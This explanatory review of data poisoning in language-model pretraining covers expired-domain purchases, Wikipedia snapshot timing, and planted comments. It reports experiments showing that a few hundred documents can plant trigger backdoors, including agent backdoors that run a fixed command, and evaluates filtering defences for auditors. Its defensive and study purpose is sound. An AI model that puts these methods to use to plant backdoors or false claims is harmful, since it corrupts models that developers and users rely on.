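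Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, an older dataset of faces, had hashes before the study. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, and only one per dataset could verify the hashes.

The main tool for downloading large image datasets, img2dataset, accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added a verification option to the tool, but according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the option is off by default and rejects some images that are still good. An auditor should therefore ask for the download settings as well as the list of hashes.

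The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these protections. This overstates the case, because CommonPool had hashes in 2023, but the three datasets they added from that year did not. The weakness is common enough to matter to an auditor, whether or not it is fundamental.

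### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Hashes can't protect a Wikipedia snapshot, because the false text is already in the official copy. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots.

The first defense is to copy articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. On English Wikipedia, editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit. If the snapshot is spread randomly over 24 hours, the chance of copying an article before a bad edit is reverted is 2.5/24, or about 10%. This should take little effort, but it offers less protection if someone uses several accounts to restore the edit.

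The second is to copy each article, wait, and then undo any edit in the copy that trusted moderators have reverted in the meantime. Half of the reversions in the study happened within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the share of eventually reverted edits left in the copy from 50% to 10%. The snapshot would be a day older, and Wikipedia would have to decide whom to trust. If anyone could alter the copy during the wait, a vandal could remove good text from it.

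Neither change helps much with articles that few people watch or with errors that look plausible. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper appeared, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

The open web is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no trusted version of a page to compare with a later one. Carlini and colleagues mention a possible defense, accepting content only if it appears on many sites, but leave it to future work. Agreement between sites would be weak evidence anyway, because so many pages are copies of one another.

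### Domains reused for profit

Most people who take over an old domain probably want visitors or advertising income. He, Govindan and colleagues looked at the history of 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that Bing returned for how-to searches in 2025. Of these, 1,669 had at least one page in the Internet Archive from before 2023.

| Archive history before ChatGPT | Machine-written sites | Other sites |
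|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five addresses archived, apparently unused or parked | 19.5% | 1.6% |
| At least five addresses archived, but none from 2020 to 2022 | 13.7% | 4.2% |

A parked domain shows only a placeholder page, often with advertisements. HackySackGame.com was parked in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit organisation. It later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

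A third of the machine-written sites had previously been unused or dormant, compared with about 6% of the others. The Internet Archive may have missed some small sites, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The counts don't prove that the domains changed hands, since an owner can return to an abandoned site. They also come from search results, so they don't measure how common such sites are in a training corpus.

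The other two thirds had apparently been active before and then switched to machine-written text. He, Govindan and colleagues compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 883 of these sites. Their detector, Binoculars, flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones. Checking for a new owner could easily miss these sites, because many may still have the same owner.

### Checking for new owners and changed content

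Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned these datasets through expired domains. They searched for domains where the images had changed and the registration record showed a purchase after the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. The owner probably had no interest in AI, but anyone who downloaded the dataset without checking hashes would have received the advertisement as training data.

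Changed content is too common to be a useful warning by itself. In LAION-400M, 4.1 million of 5.6 million domains had at least one modified image within months of the dataset's release. Researchers who checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, found nothing malicious.

An auditor can combine several signs, each of which may have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
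|---|---|---|
| Years without captures, then many new pages | Common Crawl or the Internet Archive | The crawler overlooked a small site |
| A registration or purchase date later than the first capture | The domain's public registration record | The owner forgot to renew, or sold the business along with its site |
| A new subject, language or author after the gap | Stored pages from both periods | The owner changed careers |
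| A new design | Stored HTML from both periods | Routine redesign |
| Files that no longer match their hashes | The dataset's list of hashes | Resizing or recompression |

A new design is particularly weak evidence that a site has switched to machine-written text. He, Govindan and colleagues found that 20.1% of the WordPress sites that switched had changed their visual theme, compared with 14.0% of sites that weren't mainly machine-written.

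An unused or dormant past is more informative, but still not enough to justify removing a site. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 old sites, of which 100 are machine-written. At the rates that He, Govindan and colleagues found, 33 of these 100 and 52 of the other 900 would have such a past. Of the 85 sites with this history, 39% would be machine-written, compared with 10% of the full sample, but most would still not be machine-written.

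A large corpus has too many domains to check them all by hand, so it makes sense to start with those that supply the most tokens and those behind a suspect claim. If the three sites that attribute the mill's closure to a fire all became active again in the same month after years of inactivity, the auditor should check whether they share an owner. If a domain has clearly changed owners, the auditor can judge the documents from before and after the change separately, and so keep the plumber's advice even if the new owner's pages have to be removed.

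For Wikipedia text, the public edit history shows whether an editor reverted a suspect passage soon after the snapshot. Checking whether the passage is still in the next snapshot is quicker, though it can also disappear because someone improved the article. Neither check works for text that outsiders post on ordinary websites, such as comments under an article, because there is usually no public record of edits. Domain ownership records don't help either, since the owner stays the same.

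## How many poisoned documents it takes, and what later training removes

A bad edit or a bought domain puts only a few pages into a crawl. Those pages are more likely to affect a model trained on trillions of tokens if poisoning requires a certain number of documents rather than a certain percentage of the data. Earlier research on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage. If attackers needed that, larger training sets would be harder to poison, because 0.1% of a 12-billion-token corpus is 12 million tokens, while 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's is 5.9 billion.

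### Four planted behaviours at 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 0.1% of those tokens to plant a behaviour. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with example conversations and then by teaching it to prefer the better of two answers.

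| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the text of its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison | No | Persisted as a shift in probabilities |

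Safety training left some trace of the backdoor for harmful requests. With the trigger present, the model often gave incoherent answers instead of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a behaviour this complex.

They then lowered the share of poisoned data for the gibberish backdoor only, and it still persisted at 0.001%. All their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

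Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1% was a realistic amount, because outsiders could in principle alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a snapshot, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models. The product is about 0.27%. This estimate depends heavily on Wikipedia's share of the training data. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's final mix, so the same calculation gives 0.0026%.

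### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two explanations by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination of model and corpus size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

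The planted behaviour was harmless: the model should write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure it, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how surprising text is, and a perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a probability of 1%. Text was already visibly damaged when the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

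With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the corpus this is and how many such documents would make up 0.1% of it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
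| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The share falls almost 22-fold from the first row to the last, and the backdoor works throughout. "Near-constant" is a fair description, though the effect wasn't identical across models. Anthropic's researchers carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. According to the charts in Anthropic's account, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

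Two opposing effects could produce a constant count. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. The extra runs with half and twice the data test for dilution, because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in these runs, so dilution seems to have been weak.

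Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though it took somewhat more when they were packed densely into the same training steps. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

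Fine-tuning gave similar results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the team fitted a formula for the success rate with n training examples, β of them poisoned:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, reaching the same success rate with 100,000 training examples instead of 1,000 takes only about five more poisoned ones. The team warns against extending the formula far beyond the range they tested, because others could fit the same data.

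That range also limits the main result. The models were trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Olmo 3's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 184 per parameter. The 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.000007% of a corpus that size. Nobody has published a test of whether the backdoor would still form.

Percentage remains the natural measure for one kind of harm, a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

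Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a changed with model size and training time. If a = 0.5, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 10; if a = 2, it would cut the damage by a factor of 10,000. For any positive a, a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the corpus grows. This is compatible with the backdoor results, because 250 documents can teach a model one response to one rare string without affecting how it handles other text.

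### What clean training and safety training removed

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of further clean training and safety training on several backdoors, mainly the one that made models switch to German, but not on the gibberish backdoor.

Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, even though all versions had worked almost perfectly at the start. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

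Fine-tuning removed more. In one test, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then kept training it on harmless examples. The backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 harmless examples.

To imitate safety training, the researchers treated answering in German as the forbidden behaviour and fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell close to zero in Pythia after 2,000 examples and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100. This test favoured the defence because the training examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what was planted can't choose examples this way, except where ordinary safety training already covers the behaviour, as it does for harmful requests.

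The gibberish backdoor could well be harder to remove, since ordinary post-training never shows the model the trigger followed by sensible text. Zhang and colleagues found that it survived post-training with one million poisoned tokens, but not clearly with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents fall between these amounts, at 420,000 tokens, and differ in form from the ones Zhang and colleagues used. The older result therefore doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to leave the backdoor in a finished chatbot.

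The team doesn't know whether the effects of poisoning persist through realistic post-training, and calls the earlier evidence inconclusive. It also doesn't know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or bypassing its safety training than into producing gibberish.

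### Hidden targets, agents and clean data that helps the poison

Three other studies show further limits of a single number like 250.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let a dataset's owner find out whether someone had trained a model on it. They chose a random secret prompt and response, then added documents that contained neither but changed the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on the pair. The model learned to link the prompt to the response when these documents made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

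"Learn" here means only that each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. An untouched model would pass this test about once in 2,500 tries, so a few passes are strong evidence that a model trained on the data, even though it might not write the response on its own. The researchers also had to know the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. The result means that an auditor who searches a corpus for a suspicious response and doesn't find it can't conclude that nobody planted it.

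Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour can survive in an agent, a model that acts on a computer instead of only writing text. The behaviour was to run one fixed command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents with three stages of post-training on clean data.

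It survived, and the effect was stronger in larger models. With one kind of trigger, the finished agents, from smallest to largest, produced the command for 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of test prompts. With another kind, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on benchmarks.

A prompt counts toward these percentages if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If the chance per attempt were the same for every prompt, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt. That is far lower than nine in ten, but still serious for an agent that many people use.

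The effect was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. In a single run of the largest model with the less effective trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents made the model produce the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues used a tenth as many documents, but theirs were much longer, so the total number of tokens was about the same (420,000 against 500,000). This small amount of text was enough to plant gibberish in a base model but had little effect on what a finished agent did. Hu and colleagues didn't test larger models, or behaviours that can't be reduced to a fixed string. They trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the rise in the effect with model size doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters.

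Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor during fine-tuning. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German. They then paired these lists with prompts that contained a certain first name.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | German answers when the name appears | German answers otherwise |
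|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% | 0% |
| The same 5,000, plus 100,000 clean lists with other names or none | 72.0% | 0% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model links the tendency towards German partly to the task (weight a) and partly to the name (weight b). Every poisoned example contains both, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit the data. With only these examples, the model tends to link German to the task of listing numbers, so German doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task but neither the name nor the tendency, which pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1.

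With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German rate was zero when none of the lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and zero again when all were. So neither the percentage nor the number of poisoned examples alone is enough to predict the result. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the clean data had to resemble them, since unrelated instructions did not produce it. This may be why Souly and colleagues saw little change when they added clean data in fine-tuning, because their Llama datasets always included matching harmful questions without the trigger.

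An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training a model on it alone could therefore find no effect, even though the batch would have one as part of the full corpus.

### Why a false claim is a different case

There is reason to doubt that 250 false pages can make any model believe anything, though it is an argument, not an experimental result. A rare trigger appears on no clean page, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to continue it differently. With a false claim, every page that states the truth trains the model against it, and a larger corpus usually contains more of those pages.

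Suppose again that a model's confidence simply equals a claim's share of the pages on that point:

| Planted text | Planted pages | Competing pages | Planted share | Planted share if the rest of the corpus grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response to a rare trigger | 250 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A false cause for a well-documented event | 250 | 250 | 50% | 9% |
| An invented disease that nobody else mentions | 250 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

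On this reasoning, the effect of a false claim depends on its share of the pages on that subject, which can be large even if its share of the whole corpus is tiny. But even an invented disease is harder to plant than a trigger, because the model has to connect it with questions worded in many different ways.

In *Layer of Truth*, the most direct test so far, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 simple facts, such as what object hockey players hit. Some texts gave the right answer (a puck) and others a plausible wrong one (a ball).

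| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

As the argument predicts, the models mostly kept the right answer when true texts outnumbered false ones. When the two were equally common, the models still gave the wrong answer less than half the time, presumably because they had already learned the right one in their original pretraining. Krestnikov's small models, which were trained from scratch, also usually favored whichever of two consistent answers was more frequent.

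Churina and colleagues kept the training length fixed, so raising the share of false texts also raised their number. Either the share or the number could therefore explain the result. They also found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, whereas one would expect common facts to be the best protected if only competing evidence mattered.

The brand experiments by Graf and colleagues also fit poorly with the argument. The shift in their base models depended mostly on the number of biased tokens, even though the larger models had presumably trained on more ordinary text about the same companies. That may be because opinions about brands vary across ordinary pages.

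Experiments on false claims have also used far more text than the gibberish backdoor needed. Slocum and colleagues usually saw an effect between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per claim. Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million tokens over at most 100 comparisons, or at least a million tokens each, and never tried a smaller amount for this behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and measured a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. They discuss this as a result about generalisation, so the rate at which a model adopts a particular claim may be different, but the result suggests that extra documents soon add little.

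No published experiment appears to have kept the number of false pages constant while varying the number of true ones. Until someone does this, the argument from competition is plausible and has some support, but the figure of 250 can't be converted into the number of false pages needed for a given claim.

### How practical a small count makes poisoning

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger corpus draws on more sites where someone could place text, while the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes. An attacker could easily write 250 documents and might place them on expired domains or editable pages.

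Auditors would also struggle to find so few poisoned documents. Olmo 3's final mix has 3.15 billion web documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than one chance in a thousand of including any of them. Benchmarks would not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on every test that Souly and colleagues ran.

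Anthropic, however, argues that attackers were already limited less by how many documents they could write than by whether they could get specific text into a developer's training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could always have made that page longer.

None of these pretraining experiments tested whether poisoned documents would survive crawling and filtering, because the researchers put them straight into the training data. Gibberish documents are an especially poor guide to survival, because filters that look for improbable text may well catch them. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Hu and colleagues tested more of the attack by including realistic post-training, but they too started with the poison already in the corpus, and at a 0.1% poisoning rate they used about 500,000 documents.

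Developers also have the advantage of acting second, because an attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the corpus and tests the model, and can't adjust them afterwards. This only helps if the developer carries out these checks and keeps enough information about each document to trace suspicious behaviour to its source.

The evidence is compatible with both readings. The count result means that a large corpus doesn't give developers the protection they might have expected, but it doesn't measure how likely a planted page is to get into one. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a cluster of suspicious documents just because it makes up only a millionth of the corpus. It is more useful to check whether the documents share an unusual string or claim, and how many other documents in the corpus contradict them.

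## Filtering fabricated pages out of a corpus

Planted text can change a model through training only if it passes the filters between the crawl and the finished corpus. Developers built most of these filters to remove text that is useless for training, such as error messages and keyword lists. No standard filter checks whether a claim is true or whether an author exists. The filters remove some fabricated pages, but mostly for other reasons.

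### What each filter removes

A corpus builder often starts with an address blocklist, which drops every page from a listed site without examining the text. Most lists cover spam and adult content. Adding a list of content farms, such as the one NewsGuard sells, would remove copied, spun, machine-written and false pages from those sites. A blocklist misses sites that no one has identified yet, such as new ones, and fabricated pages on respectable sites, such as the backdated papers on Zenodo. It can also remove good pages, such as those published before a domain changed hands.

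*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how incomplete such blocklists can be. The researchers studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. They used Reddit posts to find eight addresses where such tools were running. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses. It had also stored 4,353 documents from two sites that the posts didn't mention, both run by the developer of another tarpit. A blocklist based on the posts would have covered only 11% of these documents.

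Extraction software then looks for the main text of each page. An article by an invented doctor is main text, so it stays. Extraction is more useful against material that outsiders add to a page, such as advertisements and comments. Mistakes at this stage can also mislead later checks. The detector that He and Govindan used labelled a shopping site machine-written after extraction failed to remove the site's disclaimers.

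Rule-based checks, which count features such as length and symbols, work well on crude fabrication. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one common set of rules accepted 98.3% of real web text but only 36.3% of the output of a tarpit that produces titles and links without articles. The same rules accepted nearly everything from a tarpit that builds sentences from words that often follow one another in real prose. Each phrase on this second tarpit's pages looks normal, although the page as a whole makes no sense.

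Rules also miss text that is coherent but has no value. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for preparing web data, concludes that removing such text typically takes a trained model. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that rules left grammatical gambling pages and advertising in the data for a Turkish language model. The developers had to train their own quality classifier because there was no ready-made one for Turkish. Corpora in smaller languages may lack this kind of filter altogether.

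Language identification removes pages mass-translated into other languages from an English corpus, but not from a multilingual corpus that includes those languages. The classifier also doesn't check whether the text makes sense. One tarpit page was rated English with 98.5% confidence, even though its sentence about the Red Sox included the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Zhang and colleagues found this page in the published FineWeb corpus. The two crawls they searched contained 36 pages from the same tarpit, but only this one had reached FineWeb.

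Deduplication, usually with MinHash, removes copied pages and lightly edited ones. Its effect on generated text depends on whether the generator repeats itself. One tarpit served a small pool of pages under many addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 captures of it held only 55 distinct documents. The 525 captures from another tarpit and the service that supplies faulty text held 509 distinct documents.

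The last filter, the quality classifier, can remove clumsy text that passes the rules, but it may well score a fluent page with a false claim higher than a correct page that is badly written. The table shows how the filters affect each kind of fabrication.

| Filter | Copied | Spun | Machine-written | Fake persona | False but fluent | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | if listed | if listed | if listed | if listed | if listed | if listed |
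| Text extraction | no | no | no | no | only in advertisements | no |
| Rule-based checks | no | rarely | rarely | no | no | often |
| Language identification | no | no | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Deduplication | yes | light edits only | repeated pages only | no | repeated pages only | repeated pages only |
| Quality classifier | no | sometimes | sometimes, but may favour it | no | no | often |

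### Deliberately false text in three pipelines

To measure the combined effect, Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through reconstructions of the filters used to build three open corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The deliberately false text came from the service that supplies faulty material to crawlers. Three people checked 158 of the service's text documents and found at least one error in 110.

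| Text | Passed FineWeb's filters | Passed C4's filters | Passed DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately false text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit text imitating web prose | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The false text passed FineWeb's and C4's filters somewhat less often than ordinary English pages did, assuming all the crawled pages that survived were English. Under that assumption, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. The false text passed two of the pipelines more often than crawled pages as a whole, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English and the pipelines are meant to keep only English.

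Most of the rejections came from a single rule about the characters in each word, not from the errors in the false text. Much of the false text resembles technical documentation, and the rule rejected real technical documentation even more often.

The results for code are clearer. The filters of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, accepted 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They barely changed the share of faulty code. Among the service's code documents that people had checked, 66.5% were faulty before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

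Zhang and colleagues had six language models check the content, using the same definitions of an error as the human checkers, and the models did poorly. The models' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.16 and 0.57, while the three human checkers agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar scale. Narrower checks, such as the knowledge-graph screen for medical statements, may work better, but each covers only one subject.

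### Do quality classifiers favour machine-written text?

Developers usually train a quality classifier to distinguish a small set of wanted examples from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_wanted(x) / (p_wanted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is among the wanted examples and among ordinary pages. Suppose one style accounts for 6% of the wanted examples and 2% of web pages. Documents in that style score 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. A style that accounts for 20% of both scores only 0.5, although it is more typical of the wanted examples. Truth affects the score only as far as true and false documents differ in features that the classifier can detect.

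In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, stricter filtering generally improved models' scores on a science test, at least up to a point, but it often made the models worse at predicting the wanted examples themselves. The researchers conclude that the filtering classifiers measure something close to similarity in style or subject.

The choice of wanted examples therefore matters, and many of them are machine-written. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes DCLM's classifier, which was trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and on popular answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus whose developers used DCLM's classifier together with one of their own, trained on synthetic documents and on pages that a language model had rated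 as educational.

The most direct evidence of a bias toward Wikipedia's style comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in that style while keeping the information. Three classifiers then rated the educational value of both versions, on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents passed only after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the paper's summary puts this share at about 7%, but its detailed results put it at 6%.

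This shows a preference for a certain style, but not necessarily for machine-written text. The rewriting changed both the style and the writer, so a person who rewrote the pages in the same way might have raised the scores as much. The rewriting may also have made some of the pages easier to learn from.

The problem may begin with the language models that supply the training scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 documents using the criteria FineWeb's developers gave a language model. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a model's. These were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical difference may be smaller.

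Zhang and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of the deliberately false text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Differences in subject could explain much of this gap, because the false text reads like technical documentation and the crawl contains every kind of page. The false text averaged 1.21 on FineWeb-Edu's classifier, negligibly different from the 1.14 average for FineWeb's own text, and both averages are far below the usual threshold.

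Classifiers give high scores to a style that chatbots produce easily, but no published test appears to have compared their scores for human-written and machine-written documents on the same subjects and in the same style. An auditor can check whether a classifier raises the machine-written share of a particular corpus by running a detector on documents from one topic before and after filtering. For example, if 20% of the documents are machine-written and the classifier keeps 30% of them but only 15% of the others, the machine-written share rises to 33%.

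Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well a classifier filters a corpus. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that the classifiers that made training most efficient also ranked benchmark questions highest among web documents. A corpus filtered with these classifiers is more likely to contain the test questions, so part of the improvement in scores may come from leaked answers.

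Large developers disclose their filtering methods unevenly. Nait Saada and colleagues list GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers reported using quality classifiers, and *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among those whose developers used MinHash. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that for Llama 3, Meta used a classifier trained on scores from an earlier Llama model but did not release the details of its training. All of these models except Olmo 3 date from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders can't work out how much fabricated text was left just from knowing that a developer used a classifier or MinHash.

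### Comments get through, but advertisements don't

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would reach a corpus. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they took pages that Common Crawl had already stored and replaced the comments with their own short texts. They then ran the pages through filters modelled on those of Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

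| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based checks | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the language checks | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, so the overall rate is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, with no explanation for the difference. Deduplication removed none of the pages, probably because it compared whole documents and the text around the comments differed.

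The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted texts, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters judge whole pages, so a short comment under a long article has little influence.

The 0.13% is the chance that a comment would reach the corpus if someone tried to plant one on a randomly chosen page, not an estimate of how much planted text any corpus contains. It assumes that every page with comments would accept another one. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 23% of pages with comments had a form open to people without an account. If only these pages counted and they passed the filters at the same rate, the estimate would fall to 0.03%, and moderation would lower it further.

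Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but the first is a share of crawled pages before filtering and the second is a share of the documents that remain afterwards. Since the filters also remove most other pages, planted comments would make up more than 0.13% of the remaining documents if someone had planted them on every page with comments, which nobody has shown to be feasible.

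Advertisements from automated advertising networks are also third-party text, but they don't reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements. Of the slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when the page's code runs, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but in separate frames whose text isn't part of the page. The 5.6% of slots that did contain text held only automatic topic suggestions and stray program code. One factor in the product is therefore zero. Sponsored articles are an exception, because the site owner publishes them as part of the page and extraction software treats them like any other article.

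### Rewriting the corpus with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text. They split pages that had passed all the filters into passages of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
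| Random characters in place of an answer | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A meaningless trigger string | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting thus removes most unnatural text, including the kind of trigger that a backdoor may depend on, but it doesn't reliably remove harmful content. The unsafe answers that had followed the trigger string survived on 70.0% of pages, even though the trigger was usually gone. Almost two thirds of the planted claims also survived, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The test didn't measure how many true claims survived, so the other planted claims may have been lost more to careless paraphrasing than to any resistance to false claims.

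Rewriting also makes a corpus harder to audit. Every page becomes machine-written, so a detector can no longer distinguish a content farm's pages from a local historian's, and a paraphrased copy may no longer match its original. Since rewriting can raise a page's quality score, developers should score the original text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects filtered before rewriting.

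### Detectors as filters

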